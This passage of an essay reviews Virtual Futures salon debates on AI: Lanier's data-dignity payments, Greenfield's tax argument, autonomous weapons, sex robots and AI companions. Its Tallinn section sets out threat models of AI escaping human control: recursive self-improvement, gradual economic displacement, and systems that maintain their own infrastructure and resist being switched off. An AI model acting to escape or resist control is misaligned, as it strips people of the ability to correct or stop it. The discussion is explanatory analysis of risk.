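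Vinay Gupta, a blockchain specialist in the audience, asked whether a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that no central authority controls, could support the payments Lanier wanted. Lanier replied that blockchains were inefficient by design and that running everything on them would be a crime against the climate. He said that very small payments on a vast scale needed something "more statistical" and far more efficient. He probably meant estimating what people are owed instead of recording every contribution, but he did not describe such a system.

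Developers' obligations to translators remain unsettled. According to 樊, Peng said that how far developers may use copyrighted translations as training data is an open legal question. He also said that clients now expect language companies to offer more than translation, including building text collections of the kind developers use to train AI systems. This provides some paid work producing new data, which is part of what Lanier wanted, but it does not help people whose old sentences are already in the systems. Large owners of text are better placed to be paid. News Corp, for example, licensed its newspapers' articles to OpenAI in 2024. Translators of manuals and memos often do not own the rights to their work, so a licence fee would go to the client.

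Lanier still holds both halves of the position. His website lists a 2023 essay, "There is no A.I.", and a May 2026 podcast interview, "The AI Future Where Humans Get Paid to be Creative". He calls the payment proposal "data dignity". His music is missing from the usual streaming services because, according to the site, he dislikes how algorithms lump musicians together and that people often listen without knowing who is playing.

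### What Greenfield had said four months earlier

Mason had already raised the idea of selling personal data with another guest, Adam Greenfield, on 27 July 2017. He suggested that people might store their own genetic and brain data and sell it to the platforms in small amounts, as one way of providing a basic income. Alternatively, he suggested, Google's young employees, who liked the idea of a basic income, should press the company to pay its taxes. Greenfield chose the taxes and dismissed the data sales as a "dystopian vision", according to Virtual Futures' transcript.

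Taxation has a practical advantage over Lanier's plan, because nobody has to work out whose sentence helped which machine. But Lanier objected to basic income because it turned people into "wards of the state" when they had earned the money. A tax can give translators security, but it doesn't acknowledge their work. Greenfield worried instead that, without public healthcare and housing, companies would take the basic income back in fees for services the state used to provide.

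Lanier and Greenfield also disagreed about jobs, although both started from examples in which the machine's raw material was entirely human. Greenfield recalled telling advertising executives, who thought their creative spark was safe, that he could generate new campaigns from what had worked across 20th-century advertising. He mentioned Markov chains, a simple technique that chooses each next item according to what has tended to follow the last one. He concluded that very few tasks were beyond automation, and that societies should stop judging themselves by full employment.

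Greenfield's inference is the sounder of the two, because the copywriters of 1960 will not be paid again however often a machine reuses their slogans. He also went further than Lanier would have when asked whether robots could be creative. He said that machines would before long make things for their own pleasure, "or something indistinguishable from pleasure", and that they would need a legal status other than slavery. He argued from birdsong and whalesong, which he took to be expressive as well as informative. These examples are a fair reason to doubt that only humans can create, but animals' pleasure is poor evidence that software could feel pleasure too.

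### Mason's questions

Mason did not tell Lanier in November what Greenfield had said in July. If he had, Lanier would have found the question about data much harder to answer, and might have had to explain why selling one's data was dignified.

Mason usually offered a thesis of his own and let the guest correct it. He proposed to Lanier that fake news, and the manipulation of what people perceive, was a form of virtual reality. Lanier said no, because he reserved the term for a medium of personal expression that outsiders had not yet taken over. Mason did not defend the thesis, but it prompted Lanier to explain what he feared would happen if the business model of social media reached virtual reality.

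Mason was at his best when he raised a benefit and then asked about the matching harm. He mentioned that virtual reality could help treat trauma and pain, and Lanier admitted he had been too cynical about the trauma research until other teams repeated the results. Mason then asked whether virtual reality could also cause trauma. Lanier said yes and gave examples from research with Jeremy Bailenson of Stanford. Researchers had changed people's avatars, the figures that represent them in a virtual world, which made them more racist, or less confident in a negotiation, without their noticing.

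Mason did not question the argument about AI in the same way. Lanier finished by saying that the dogma of AI destroyed human dignity and people's ability to make a living, and Mason replied that he would "hand this back to some humans". It was a good joke, but Mason missed the chance to ask about AlphaGo Zero, or who would pay the translators. In fairness, Lanier was hard to interrupt. Earlier he had told Mason that he could not ask another question yet, and he had answered a question about the psychedelics advocate Timothy Leary with a long story about smuggling Leary past a guard in the boot of a car.

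Mason relied on the audience for expertise and called on people he knew. He introduced Gupta by name, and Trudy Barber as "the UK's leading cybersexpert". Gupta voiced the sharpest disagreement of the night. When Lanier called cryptocurrencies Ponzi schemes, frauds that pay early investors with later investors' money, Gupta replied that all currencies were Ponzi schemes.

Greenfield had noticed the lack of argument at his own salon. He said he hoped somebody in the crowd radically disagreed with him and Mason, because otherwise the evening was of no value to anybody. Mason apologised and briefly played an enthusiastic cryptocurrency investor. Later, Mason challenged him more seriously by asking whether people should just accept that humans were here to train the machines that would replace them. Greenfield called this a privileged position, easy for people with food, housing and healthcare,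 and an abdication of responsibility for everyone else.

Both interviews ended with a request for hope. Greenfield told the audience to get into the streets and organise. Lanier recommended speaking truth to power, giving up social media or using it very carefully, and trying to save governments, which he now thought fragile. While thanking the sponsors afterwards, Mason mentioned that the recording would be free for anyone to reuse. Lanier said this was part of what was destroying the world. Mason offered to put it behind a paywall, and Lanier replied that Mason would have to pay the audience, because they had created it.

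Mason ended both evenings by warning that "some things that may seem imminent or inevitable never actually happen". This fits Lanier's complaint about telling translators they are obsolete, but it applies equally to the five-year plan for Facebook.

### The other critics

Ed Finn, whom Mason interviewed two weeks after Lanier, came closest to Lanier's view of AI as concealed human work. No transcript of the evening has appeared, but Richard Marshall's 3:AM Magazine review of Finn's *What Algorithms Want* describes the book's account of Netflix, which used human taggers alongside its algorithms to sort films into 76,897 genres. The example is a useful correction to Lanier because it shows that a company can pay people for work it hides.

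Edward A. Lee was more optimistic. The website for his book, Plato and the Nerd, describes humans and technology as evolving together, with people developing machines that extend their abilities, and says that "complementarity is more likely than competition". Chinese translators seem to experience both, since according to 樊, 99.1 per cent of professionals now work with machines, and they still have to compete with them on price.

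James Bridle focused on understanding rather than labour. In announcing Bridle's salon, Virtual Futures called for new metaphors and described computers as tools for asking questions rather than giving answers. *James Bridle's New Dark Age*, a review in Burlington Contemporary, praises Bridle's book for avoiding both utopia and dystopia, which Bridle regards as products of the same deterministic thinking.

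Brett Frischmann's argument resembles Lanier's about advertising but is much broader. When Virtual Futures announced his interview with Mason, it listed fitness trackers and electronic contracts among the things that make people programmable.

Douglas Rushkoff, who had challenged IBM's vocabulary in 2015, returned for salons in June 2017 and February 2019. The page for the 2017 salon describes Rushkoff's career and the Team Human podcast, with little about the evening. The 2019 salon was at the British Library with the journalist George Monbiot, and Virtual Futures' *Team Human* (2019) advertised an account of the "antihuman agenda" in technologies, markets and institutions. In the book of the same name, Rushkoff rejects the idea that technology, and not people, drives history, according to Shareable's *Recap* of a different talk. In July 2018, Mason produced a live recording of the podcast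 in London, where Rushkoff and the biologist Rupert Sheldrake discussed how to escape the habit of seeing "humanity as machines", in the words of Team Human's *Live In London Part 2*. Lanier objected to the opposite habit of seeing machines as independent beings, but both he and Rushkoff feared that people would come to think of themselves as replaceable.

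## Dangers argued over: superintelligence, autonomous weapons and sex robots

Lanier called the independence of AI a fantasy. Jaan Tallinn, who spoke at the same venue on 5 July 2017, four months before Lanier, thought machines could become independent and that humanity might not survive it. Virtual Futures' page for the event has no transcript, so the nearest record of Tallinn's views is an interview from six weeks earlier.

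### The intelligence explosion

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Because those activities include designing machines, it could design a better machine, which could then do the same. Good thought this would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

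Tallinn's version of the danger starts earlier. In Pioneers' *Technology*, the May 2017 interview, he called AI "a meta-tech", meaning a technology that can develop technology of its own. He said his concern began "when you remove humans from the research loop". A machine only has to be good at AI research for that to happen, even if people still beat it at other things.

Tallinn explained the mechanism in April 2026 on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Manifold. Developers already use AI to write code for training its successors, and chip designers use it to help design the chips that later systems will run on. He said that a process that speeds itself up grows exponentially, as when more viruses cause more infections.

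The comparison with viruses also shows how the argument could fail. An epidemic grows exponentially only while there are plenty of people left to infect, and AI research may run short of easy discoveries. A simple model makes the disagreement precise:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the ability of AI to do AI research, k is a constant, and p measures how strongly that ability speeds up further progress. If p is 1, ability doubles at regular intervals, which is Tallinn's exponential. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If p is 1.5, the tenth doubling takes 16 days, and ability grows to infinity within three and a half years unless something outside the model, such as the electricity supply, stops it. If p is 0.5, the tenth doubling takes almost 23 years.

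Nobody knows the value of p, but the history of computer chips is a reason to expect a low one. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that each doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. AI could supply the extra researchers cheaply, since software is easy to copy, but the copies and their experiments would need computing power.

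Two measurements from October 2026 differ on how well AI can do AI research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. It designed experiments for a fixed coding agent to run, then drew the conclusions. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task, and this efficiency had been doubling about every three months. But in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent.

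AI therefore seems better at choosing experiments than at having the original idea, and the slowest part of a job limits how fast the whole job gets done. If AI did nine-tenths of the research instantly and the rest took as long as before, progress would be ten times faster, which would be an enormous change but not the intelligence explosion Good described.

### Why Tallinn expects extinction

Tallinn's case no longer depends on an intelligence explosion. He asked Manifold's listeners to imagine an AI company that keeps replacing its staff with software until it replaces even the chief executive. If other firms did the same, the economy would gradually turn to serving machines. Data centres would outcompete farms for land, and people might starve even though no machine intended to harm them.

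This could happen at an ordinary pace, so the objection about slowing research affects when it happens more than whether it does. The assumption that everyone would let it happen is weaker. Tallinn himself pointed out that companies could presumably have made money from cloning humans, but that societies stopped them.

Tallinn has two answers to people who would simply switch the machines off. One is that a system able to maintain its own infrastructure would be as hard to unplug as Covid. The other, from Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), is that competitors in a race cannot easily leave it. In the same interview he ranked AI as the greatest existential risk, ahead of synthetic biology. He argued that an AI with the wrong goals is probably easier to build than one with the right goals, so a species barely clever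 enough to build either will probably build the wrong one.

Hsu also asked about Nick Land, a philosopher who taught at Warwick and spoke at the first Virtual Futures conference. Tallinn hardly knew Land's work but liked one idea, which he remembered as a future AI civilisation reaching back through capitalism to bring itself into existence. He said people were now witnessing this. Some of Land's readers in Silicon Valley look forward to it, but Tallinn wants to prevent it.

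In 2017, Tallinn thought it was too early for treaties on most technology and wanted governments only to improve their ability to make enforceable rules. By December 2026, he wanted a moratorium on developing the most advanced models, according to International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026). He told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if AI escaped human control. Dina's *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (2026) reports that existing models could stay in use.

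Tallinn led the first big investment in Anthropic, a $124 million round in 2021. Self-interest doesn't explain his position well, because a freeze would stop the company from building the products its investors are counting on. Still, a freeze that left existing models on sale could preserve Anthropic's lead, and some critics suspect that the industry's calls for rules are meant to protect the largest developers.

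His investment is harder to defend. He declined a board seat because it would have conflicted with his campaigning, and he told Manifold that he cannot make any company do what it does not want to do. He has therefore helped fund a competitor in the race he wants to stop, with little say in how it behaves. He credited Anthropic with restraint for holding back its Mythos model that spring, but he had no direct part in that decision.

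### Autonomous weapons

Even in 2017, Tallinn made military technology the one exception to his view on treaties, telling Pioneers that "the time is ripe for international agreements". A week later, on 31 May, Virtual Futures held "Autonomous Killing Machines" at a Science Museum late opening. O'Hara's short published account explains the choice of speakers but does not give their arguments.

O'Hara says that he, the cognitive scientist Mark Bishop and the economist Jonathan Tepper all knew that algorithms with the power to make life-or-death decisions were already in use. He does not say what Tepper contributed, but finance has long experience of letting machines act faster than people can check them. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour, partly because trading programs were reacting to one another. An automatic five-second pause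 on a Chicago futures exchange helped stop the fall, and exchanges later cancelled the most absurd trades. Opposing armies have no similar mechanism for pausing their weapons, and the deaths those weapons cause cannot be reversed.

Such programs can produce absurd results even when they work as designed. In 2011 two Amazon sellers used software to price the same book about flies. One program always set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27 per cent, well past the point where a human bookseller would have noticed, until one copy cost more than $23 million.

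Bishop has argued in his published work that no computer understands anything. He defends the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating the symbols. The answers may be perfect, but the person does not understand them. Searle concluded that a computer does not understand the symbols it manipulates either, because it too only follows rules.

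Bishop adds an argument about consciousness that he calls "Dancing with Pixies". A program with a fixed input goes through a fixed series of states. So does a clock, and each of its states could be paired with a state of the program. If going through the program's states were enough for consciousness, the clock would be conscious too, and there would be little minds everywhere. Bishop finds this absurd and concludes that running a program is not enough. Critics reply that a computer, unlike the clock, would have responded differently to a different input. Bishop answers that responses the machine never makes have no effect on what physically happens in it, so they cannot make it conscious.

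Bishop's arguments don't settle how well a machine can perform. If the answers from the Chinese room are perfect, they are as useful as a Chinese speaker's, and the same is true of plans. On Manifold, Tallinn complained that people confuse consciousness with competence, and his fears require only competence. So even if Bishop is right, his arguments give little reason to think a capable machine would be safe.

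They matter more on a battlefield, where the unexpected is common. In *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, a 2014 New Scientist article, Bishop was especially worried about robotic weapons because current AI was not very good and could easily escalate a conflict. A soldier ordered to shoot armed men may refuse to fire on realising that one of them is a shepherd or is trying to surrender, but a weapon that only matches patterns will fire if the pattern fits. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued instead that machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers because they do not panic or take revenge. His argument is strongest at sea or against incoming missiles, where there are few civilians to misidentify. In a town, a machine without understanding seems more dangerous than a frightened soldier, because every copy of it will make the same mistake.

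António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called in 2023 for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. No such treaty is in force. Most governments have voted for talks on new rules, but the expert group that discusses them in Geneva works by consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement.

Even a treaty might not cover the most important current systems. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an American targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose model the system reportedly used, says a human makes the final decision, so Maven is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. But if the people approving targets have too little time to question them, their approval adds little protection.

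### Sex robots

The campaign against sex robots borrowed from the campaign against autonomous weapons. Kathleen Richardson, a robot ethics researcher, launched it with Erik Billing in 2015, shortly after Tallinn's Future of Life Institute published an open letter on autonomous weapons. An Oxford academic who had signed the letter said he would not sign a similar one about sex robots. Richardson took up the comparison in *Are Sex Robots as Bad as Killer Robots?*

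Mason put the campaign's case to the panel that November in an opening speech made up largely of jokes. He said that people who buy sex often see the seller as a thing, and that a robot, which is a thing, reinforces the habit. The argument is about the treatment of women, so it does not matter whether the robot can suffer. Richardson wanted a ban on the models that look human, according to The Irish Times' *Sex robots should be banned expert tells web summit*.

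Devlin agreed, in *In defence of sex machines*, that society already has enough trouble with sexual objectification. On the panel, she argued that a ban would shut down a new technology before anyone had explored what else it could be. She called the sex robot a "blank canvas" that could appeal to people other than straight men and did not have to look human.

Nobody from the campaign was on stage, and the best reply came from an audience member. The questioner described Roxxxy, a robot that Devlin had said cost about $6,000 and that reportedly had a "Shy Sarah" setting, which simulated reluctance during sex. The questioner argued that few people would have the money or energy to design their own robot, so this was the kind that would sell. Devlin admitted that it was "kind of grim" and hoped that buyers would reject it and make something better. When the questioner asked how to prevent such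 products, Barber joked about taking robots to a pizzeria.

The questioner had found the weak point in Devlin's argument, because she had shown that sex robots could be different but had given no reason to think that companies would make them that way. Another audience member suggested building and selling an alternative instead of lobbying Parliament, and Devlin liked the idea.

Virtual Futures has no transcript of John Danaher's evening with Devlin in March 2018, but his chapter in the book they discussed sets out his position. He thinks most objections to sex robots claim that the robots symbolise something bad about women or consent, and that this will have bad consequences. Danaher replies that designers can change the symbolism, and that the consequences are uncertain and might even be good. He prefers cautious experiments to a ban.

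In a separate article, he made a tentative case for criminalising robots that imitate children or rape victims, even if their use harmed nobody else. Devlin had also called child robots very concerning in 2015, and pointed out that the law already covers computer-generated obscene images of children. Their disagreement with Richardson is about robots that represent consenting adults.

Devlin says in UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Kate Devlin* that she has never found evidence that sex robots lead to violence against women. That is only mildly reassuring, since evidence about these robots is scarce and so few people have owned one. By her book launch in October 2018, the subject had widened to machines that might one day "care for us and about us", in the words of Virtual Futures.

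Software companions arrived first, as Pearson had expected, although his forecasts for 2025 also included AIs that demanded sex lives of their own. He told the 2015 panel that people would have a close relationship with an AI before they had sex with it, and that the robot would be "just a front-end device". After the companion app Replika removed erotic role play in 2023, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that users felt their companion had become someone else, and many mourned it. In further studies, users of such apps reported feeling closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend.

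It is less clear whether this harms them. In a four-week experiment with 981 people, Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025) found that those who used a chatbot the most each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Some heavy users may be like the robot-dog owners Lanier was willing to excuse.

These findings support Richardson's worry that people will look to machines for intimacy, but they weaken the case for her remedy. A ban on human-shaped robots would not cover Replika, a phone program that its users became attached to. Those users also learned that a company could change their partner overnight. Mason had asked the 2015 panel who would own the data from people's sex lives with machines. Pearson didn't know, and Barber imagined a Pepsi advertisement appearing at the crucial moment.
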